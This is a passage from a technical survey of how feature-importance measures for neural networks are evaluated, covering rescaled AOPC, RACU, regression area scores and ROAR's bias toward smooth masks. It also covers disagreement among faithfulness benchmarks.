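Rescaling usually changed the order of the models more than the order of the measures. SNLI with the least relevant tokens removed first is an exception, although the paper describes the pattern as consistent across all datasets. The low value for AG-News is based on only three models, so a few swaps have a large effect. Edin and colleagues conclude that earlier comparisons between models should be re-examined, but they did not recalculate the results of the eleven studies.

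Rescaling can't change the order of the measures for a single text and model, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same number. It can change their order when scores are averaged over a dataset, because each text has its own limits. Suppose one text allows scores from 0 to 0.2 and another from 0 to 0.8. Measure A scores 0.20 and 0.40, for a raw average of 0.30, and measure B scores 0.05 and 0.60, for a raw average of 0.325. After rescaling, A averages 0.75 and B averages 0.50, so their order reverses. The raw average gives more weight to texts that allow large differences in score.

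Some differences between models remain after rescaling. The best measure, DecompX, follows each token's contribution through a transformer's layers. On longer Yelp reviews, it scored 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB but only 0.44 for the corresponding RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest that the measures' simplifying assumptions, such as features acting independently, fit the RoBERTa model less well, but they have not tested this.

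Rescaling also doesn't correct for distribution shift. GPT-2 has no mask token, so the experiments replaced words with its end-of-text token. The two orders of removal then gave similar scores on SNLI, perhaps because a text that seems to end in the middle disrupts the model's predictions whichever word is replaced. The limits may have the same problem if the search exploits the model's errors, and an importance measure would then get a low score for failing to find those errors.

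#### Comparison with RACU

Some real order of removal achieves the limits in exact NAOPC, but RACU's ideal ranking is often impossible to achieve. In the four small models, even the best possible orders score between 25% and 55% on RACU. RACU therefore shares some of raw AOPC's weakness for comparing models, because it divides by how much performance there is to lose and doesn't account for how many features the model needs.

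RACU has the advantage that a score of zero always matches random masking. In NAOPC, zero is the score of the worst possible order, and a random order scores 0.33 on the OR model and 0.67 on the AND model, so a score of 0.50 is better than random on the OR model but worse on the AND model. Dividing a measure's improvement over random masking by the largest possible improvement would solve both problems, but it would still require the computationally heavy search.

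### Area scores for regression

Deletion and insertion tests usually measure the area between the prediction curve and the horizontal axis. With a regression model, which predicts a number such as the price of a house, replacing features one at a time can make the prediction rise and fall repeatedly, and the curve may be far from zero at both ends. Hama and colleagues therefore measure the area from a straight line between the two ends of the curve instead.

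Their test starts with one input, $x$, and replaces its features with those of a reference input, $x'$, which may be another real example. If $\tilde x^{(j)}$ is the input after $j$ of the $n$ replacements, the score is

$$\mathrm{ABC} = \sum_{j=0}^{n} f(\tilde x^{(j)}) - \frac{n+1}{2}\big(f(x) + f(x')\big)$$

This score is called ABC, as in RACU's early version, but the second curve here is a straight line, not the average result of random masking. For insertion, the features expected to raise the prediction most come first, and a larger area above the line is better. For deletion, the features expected to lower it most come first, and the score is the area below the line.

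If each feature makes a separate, fixed contribution, random orders follow the straight line on average. When features interact, random orders may depart from it. In the OR model above, for example, random removal leaves the output well above the line until late in the process. The researchers prove that the average insertion and deletion areas for random orders always sum to zero, so zero is a fair baseline for the sum of the two areas even when features interact. In one of their experiments, random orders averaged 3.8 for insertion and −3.8 for deletion.

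#### Shapley values and the best area

SHAP is based on Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of adding features. Hama and colleagues prove by a counterexample that sorting features by Shapley value need not give the best area. Suppose three features raise a prediction from 0 by 3, 2 and 1 when each is added alone, but the first two overlap, so having both subtracts 1.5. The Shapley value divides that loss equally between the two, giving values of 2.25, 1.25 and 1.

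| Order of insertion | Start | One feature | Two features | Three features | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By Shapley value: 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 11 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 11.5 |

The second order has a larger area because it postpones the overlap. Shapley values average over all orders, while the area uses only one, so an importance measure could calculate Shapley values perfectly and still get less than the best score. The two approaches agree for logistic regression and any other model whose output always rises with a weighted sum of its features. If such a model is also differentiable, Integrated Gradients gives the best order too.

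#### The choice of reference

The researchers tested six importance measures on predictions of house prices in Bangalore and of the mass of particle pairs in electron collisions at CERN. Kernel SHAP did best overall, and Integrated Gradients came close with much less computation. On the housing data, the plain gradient did worse than random.

The results depended on the reference input. For the collision data, when the reference was another randomly chosen collision, LIME had an insertion area of 27.0, close to the 28.4 for Integrated Gradients. With average values as the reference, LIME fell to 11.9 and Integrated Gradients only to 21.5. For one pair of collisions, the insertion area was over 150, about five times the average for Kernel SHAP in the same test, because of an extreme response to artificial inputs that mixed features from the two collisions.

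The fill value has just as large an effect on images. Hama and colleagues applied the usual deletion test, in which a smaller area is better, to one photograph of an albatross. The area was 0.270 with a black reference image, 0.366 with white, 0.663 with the average colour and 0.981 with a blurred copy.

#### ROAR on tabular data

They also used ROAR to compare Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients on both regression tasks. They removed the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of features, replacing numerical features with their average and categorical features with their most common value, and retrained the model each time. Because the tasks were regression, they measured the error on test data, which should rise quickly if the ranking is good.

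The error rose in nearly a straight line for both measures, although both had clearly beaten random orders in the insertion and deletion tests. Sorting features by the size of their scores was hardly better than sorting them by signed value, which surprised the researchers because the signs should not matter for a test of overall error. On the housing data, Integrated Gradients did better than Kernel SHAP when features were sorted by size, whereas Kernel SHAP had done better in the insertion test.

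The researchers suggest that either neither measure finds the features that matter for accuracy, or a retrained model can replace the removed features with combinations of others. The second explanation is especially plausible for the collision data, where eight of the 16 features can be calculated from the other eight. This redundancy also makes the straight line a doubtful standard. Removing random features may barely raise the error until late in the test, so a ranking that produces a straight line could still be much better than random. The published comparison doesn't include a random ranking to check this against.

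## Blurred masks and misleading gains, 2021 to 2026

Blurring a heatmap can improve its ROAR result, even though the blur doesn't use the model that the heatmap explains. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reported this effect in 2021 while testing a new importance measure, InputIBA, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. InputIBA adds as much noise to an image as it can without losing the prediction, and gives high scores to the pixels it has to leave clear. Its heatmaps are finely detailed, and in ROAR it came slightly behind Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations, which produce smoother ones. Extremal Perturbations looks for a smooth mask that preserves the prediction. The researchers suspected that smoothness explained the difference, so they smoothed InputIBA's heatmaps and repeated the test. InputIBA then did about as well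 as the other two.

The paper gives this little weight because all three measures had clearly found important pixels. But on ImageNet, InputIBA had the best deletion and insertion results, and it concentrated its scores inside hand-drawn boxes around the objects better than Grad-CAM did (0.476 against 0.283). In ROAR the coarser heatmaps came first, and a simple filter removed their lead.

### Why blurring can't add information

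Song and colleagues turned this observation into a general argument in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which they first posted in 2023 and revised for a workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They rely on the data processing inequality, a theorem about what happens to information when someone processes data. A photocopier can lose words from a letter, but it can't restore words that were already missing. In symbols, suppose $A$ depends on $Z$, and someone computes $\tilde A$ from $A$ alone, perhaps with the help of random numbers. Then

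$$I(Z;\tilde A) \le I(Z;A)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. In their argument, $A$ is a heatmap, $\tilde A$ is the blurred heatmap, and $Z$ stands for the trained model together with the importance measure. A heatmap also depends on the image, so they hold the image $X$ fixed:

$$I(Z;\tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X)$$

Information here means how much we can learn from an image's heatmap about which model and measure produced it. If two classifiers give the same heatmap for a photograph, we can't use it to tell them apart. Blurring can remove information by making different heatmaps look alike, but it can't add any, because identical heatmaps stay identical.

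ROAR instead measures the accuracy of a retrained model, which depends on how much the masked images reveal about the label. The inequality doesn't limit how blurring the heatmap changes this, so accuracy may rise or fall. If it falls, the heatmap gets a better ROAR result even though it contains no more information about the model than before.

The improvement therefore can't come from new information, but the blurred heatmap could still be a better explanation than the original. Ten noisy thermometer readings contain at least as much information as their average, yet the average is usually a better estimate of the temperature than any one reading. Blurring could improve a heatmap in the same way if neighbouring pixels are about equally important and the errors in their scores are mostly independent.

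### A counterexample with two bits

Song and colleagues also prove that ROAR can reward a processing step that destroys all the information about the model. Each example in their proof has two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that are independent coin flips with values of 0 or 1. The label equals $X_1$, so $X_2$ is useless for predicting it. The heatmap ranks each feature first with probability one half, and ROAR masks the top-ranked feature by setting it to 0.

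| Heatmap | Feature masked | Feature left | Best accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ranks $X_1$ first | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | 50% |
| Original, ranks $X_2$ first | $X_2$ | $X_1$ | 100% |
| Processed, always ranks $X_1$ first | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | 50% |

The original heatmap gives the top feature a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. The processing step adds the two scores, then gives the first feature the total and the second slightly less. The total is always 3, so the processed heatmap is always the same and contains no information about the model. Retrained accuracy, averaged over the two possible original heatmaps, is 75%. After processing, it is 50%, which is a better ROAR result. The figures are the same if one model learns from a mixture of both kinds of masked example.

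The proof shows only that such cases exist. The processing step isn't a blur, and it succeeds because the feature it always ranks first happens to determine the label. If the label were equal to $X_2$, the same step would raise accuracy from 75% to 100%, which is a worse ROAR result.

Whether the processed heatmap is a worse explanation depends on why the two original heatmaps differ. If there are two models, one using $X_1$ and the other $X_2$, the original heatmap is right about both and the processed heatmap is wrong about the second. ROAR then gives the worse explanation a better score. But if there is one accurate model, it must use $X_1$, and the heatmaps differ because of the importance measures. The processed heatmap is then always right, although it contains no information about the model, and the original is wrong half the time. Song and colleagues' definition of $Z$ covers both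 cases, so a heatmap can lose information in their sense without becoming less faithful.

### Blurring real heatmaps

To find out whether the effect occurs in practice, Song and colleagues tested two filters on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species). The Gaussian filter, with a standard deviation of only one pixel, replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it. Max-pooling replaces each score with the highest score in the surrounding 3 by 3 square. The researchers applied both filters to nine kinds of heatmap, including baselines, and masked 10%, 30% and 50% of the pixels. They averaged every result over five runs.

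That made 81 comparisons between filtered and unfiltered heatmaps for each filter. In ROAR, the Gaussian filter lowered accuracy in 76 of them and max-pooling in 74. In ROAD, which disguises the masked pixels, the counts were 78 and 76. If filtering made no difference, accuracy would fall in about 40. The counts don't reflect the size of each change, which was sometimes small, and the comparisons aren't independent because they share datasets and heatmaps. But the direction is consistent, and the improvements were largest on CUB-200.

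The filters had no clear effect on Grad-CAM. Each of its scores covers a large area of the image, so its heatmaps are already smooth and a small blur hardly changes them. This exception fits the explanation that smoother heatmaps do better on ROAR.

Song and colleagues also measured how rough the masks were before any filtering, using total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a 4 by 4 image, 24 pairs of pixels share an edge. A chessboard mask hides exactly one pixel in all 24 pairs, while a mask that covers the left half does so in only four. Both masks hide eight pixels, but the chessboard mask has six times the total variation.

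Smoother masks were associated with lower accuracy after retraining. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy between heatmaps that a linear fit on roughness accounts for.

| Masking ratio | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Mask roughness alone could have predicted most of the ROAR ranking without any retraining. However, each line is based on about ten points, and the correlation alone doesn't show that smoothness lowers accuracy, since better importance measures might also tend to produce smoother heatmaps. The filtering experiment is stronger evidence because it changed a heatmap's smoothness without changing the model or the importance measure.

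This bias may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well in the 2018 photograph experiments. The data processing inequality doesn't apply to them, though, because they run the model again on each noisy copy of an image, which could add new information. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested SmoothGrad and VarGrad with a set of metrics that excluded ROAR. Neither method substantially improved faithfulness, so the earlier gains may depend on the test used.

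Smoothness and class leakage can push a ROAR result in opposite directions, so a good result doesn't mean that leakage was absent.

### Random pixels and random blocks

The most direct evidence that mask shape matters comes from masks made without a heatmap. In CUB-200 photographs, Song and colleagues hid either pixels scattered randomly over the whole image, which is the usual random baseline, or a single randomly placed rectangle of the same total area. The table gives accuracy after retraining, in per cent.

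| Masking ratio | Scattered pixels | One block | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 | 9.70 |
| 30% | 72.69 | 43.84 | 28.85 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 | 42.84 |
| 70% | 67.72 | 17.05 | 50.67 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 | 56.62 |

With 90% of the pixels masked, a model could still identify more than 60% of the birds when the remaining pixels were scattered, but hardly any when a block mask left only a strip visible. From 10% to 90% masking, the area between the two accuracy curves is about 0.31, an average gap of 39 percentage points. Neither method uses the model, so the whole gap comes from the shape of the masks.

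A 39-point gap is large for these benchmarks. In the 2018 experiments, using SmoothGrad-Squared to mask 90% of the pixels left 12.40% accuracy on Birdsnap's bird photographs. Masking a random block left less than half that accuracy on CUB-200, although scattered masks did less damage there than on Birdsnap. The datasets and training differ, so a random block might not beat SmoothGrad-Squared on the same photographs, but the result shows that masking can produce very low accuracy without using any explanation of the model.

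The choice of random baseline therefore affects any score that measures distance from it, such as RACU. Suppose accuracy on fully masked CUB-200 images is 0.5%, the rate from guessing among 200 species, and the calculation covers only masking ratios from 10% to 90%. With scattered pixels as the baseline, the random block gets a RACU of about 56%, which would usually suggest a fairly faithful importance measure. With the block as the baseline, scattered pixels get about −127%.

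A real importance measure could fall between the two random baselines. If its curve ran exactly halfway between theirs, it would score about 28% against scattered pixels and −63% against blocks, so whether it counted as better than random would depend on the baseline.

Blocks aren't a neutral baseline either. Any rectangle that covers more than half of a photograph must cover its centre, where the bird usually is. A fairer comparison would use random masks that are as rough as the measure's own. For example, each photograph could get a mask computed for another, which would keep the typical shape and position but remove any connection to the image.

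Without retraining, scattered masks can have the opposite effect. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added a random ranking to a masking test that doesn't retrain the model, and concluded that performance falls partly because the remaining pixels are isolated, which makes the image look unfamiliar. It then tried a fairer comparison, with Grad-CAM as the reference. Scattered pixels can therefore be a harder baseline to beat when the model stays fixed than when a new model can learn to fill the gaps. An importance measure may score better than random in one test and worse in the other just because only one of them includes retraining.

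### When a smooth mask is the better one

A preference for smooth masks can be reasonable. Hiding every other pixel of a bird's head leaves the beak and eye easy to recognise, so a test meant to remove the head has to mask it as a region. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) likewise point out that the information in images usually lies in the relationships between many pixels, so changing individual pixels is unlikely to affect a prediction much. If the model recognises a bird by its whole head, a heatmap that marks the whole head is more faithful than one that marks a few dots on it.

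Some evidence also suggests that the fine detail in gradient heatmaps is mostly noise. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found that these heatmaps contain much more fine detail than those from methods that only observe the model's output. When the researchers filtered this detail out, the smoothed gradient was still a good approximation of the original. They argue that much of the detail is an artefact and that removing it improves the explanation. If so, smoothing discards errors and keeps the useful signal, as averaging does in the thermometer case.

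However, noise removal can't explain the difference between random pixels and random blocks, because neither contains a signal to recover. Part of the advantage of smooth masks must therefore come from how images store information, regardless of the quality of the explanation. The experiments by Song and colleagues don't separate this effect from any real improvement that blurring made to the heatmaps.

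Pihlgren and Främling divided images into about 49 segments, hid different combinations of segments, and used the changes in the model's output to score each one. They compared several scoring formulas, including those of LIME, SHAP and RISE. They divided the images either into a regular grid or into segments that follow the colours in the image. They also compared giving all the pixels in a segment the same score with blending the scores smoothly across the borders. Their test measured the gap between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, without retraining the models.

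| Segments and scores | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one score per segment | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| Grid, blended scores | 16.5 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Segments that follow colours, blended scores | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

The figures are average gaps in per cent, and higher is better. Changing the formula within a row changed the gap by at most 1.4 points, while moving from the top row to the bottom raised it by 2.9 to 3.8 points. Comparing the original version of RISE, which blends its scores, with a version of LIME that doesn't could make a gain from blending look like a gain from RISE's formula.

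The step from the first row to the second is close to a blur. The blended scores are computed from the same segment scores without running the model again, so by the data processing inequality they contain no more information about the model. The result still improved for every formula. One reason may be that pixels near the middle of an important segment matter more than those at its edge. Another may be that, without blending, pixels in the same segment have equal scores, so the test removes them in an arbitrary order. A masking test can't show which reason is right, because the smoother heatmap would score better in either case.

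Song and colleagues advise against ranking importance measures by ROAR or ROAD scores alone, though they don't tell researchers to abandon either test. They recommend publishing the total variation of the masks with the results, so that readers can see whether a new measure beats others whose masks are equally smooth. They also warn that ROAR results partly reflect the structure of the data, independently of the model or the explanation. Their experiments cover only images, and they leave text and graphs to future work. In text, a block would be a run of neighbouring words, whereas the usual random baseline masks words scattered throughout the text.

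### Disagreement between benchmarks

Mask shape is one of several choices that can change which importance measure looks best. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually rank measures in different orders. It also cites Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heatmap that can outscore leading methods on existing metrics.

Klein and colleagues ran the largest of the recent comparisons, testing 17 importance measures with 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. They used photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, and produced 326,790 heatmaps. For each measure, they checked whether the metrics agreed on its rank more closely than random rankings would. On images, the metrics usually agreed about Kernel SHAP and two related measures. For four others, including input times gradient, the metrics agreed significantly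 in only about 27% of cases. A researcher who picks one or two metrics could therefore make such a measure look good or bad. Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting both the average rank and how much the ranks vary.

Rankings also change when the metric stays the same. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested eight importance measures on six network architectures and four datasets, without retraining. Two rankings counted as strongly correlated if their Spearman correlation was above 0.8.

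| What changed between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Order of removal | 0 of 9 |

Rankings from different stages of the same training run were very similar, so the disagreement isn't just random variation. ROAD was no more consistent. Duan and colleagues tried four combinations of model, dataset and removal order, and no two rankings were strongly correlated. Some of these differences may be real, since a measure can explain one network better than another. That can't explain why rankings differ between removal orders for the same model and dataset, though the two orders test different parts of a ranking.

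Duan and colleagues combine the results of 26 tests into one ranking, in which input times gradient comes first and Integrated Gradients second. They expect the biases of individual tests to cancel out as the tests become more varied. Biases can cancel out only if they differ between tests. If every test is biased towards the same mask shape, adding tests makes the ranking more stable but does not remove the bias.

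The value that replaces masked pixels is another source of disagreement. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 fills and found that deletion rankings depended heavily on the choice. It also proves that this happens even with a linear model. Suppose one feature has a weight of 3 and a value of 1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 5. Setting them to zero changes the output by 3 and 5, so the second feature matters more. Adding random noise with an average of 0.5 changes the output by an average of 1.5 and 0.5, so the first matters more. Both input times gradient and the plain gradient describe the model correctly, but the former gives the right order for the zero fill and the latter gives it for the noise.

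Insertion rankings were much more stable, but this stability was misleading. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data. Because insertion starts from pure fill, it favours heatmaps that quickly make the image look normal again, whichever fill the test uses. Among the existing fills, those that removed more information also made the images less like the training data. Picard and colleagues instead compute a separate fill for each network, an image that produces no activity just before the network's final layer. This improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it.

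In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that some disagreement among criteria is unavoidable because "faithful" leaves several questions open. Two common criteria show why. Sufficiency measures how much the model's output falls when only the selected features remain, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures how much it falls when those features are removed, so a large fall is good. Suppose an input has features A, B and C, and the model adds 0.6 to its output if A or B is present and 0.4 if C is present. Each explanation may select only one feature.

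| Feature selected | Output with only this feature | Fall (sufficiency) | Output without this feature | Fall (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A is the better explanation by sufficiency and C by comprehensiveness. Neither result is a measurement error, because A does more than C by itself, but B can replace A and nothing can replace C.

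Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who tests an explanation should justify the criterion by what the explanation is for. Their example is the notice of principal reasons that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. They find that the notice's form and purpose justify some of the design choices in one bank's proposed method for selecting those reasons, but leave others open. Their framework covers only tests that change the input and leave the model fixed, so it doesn't cover ROAR.
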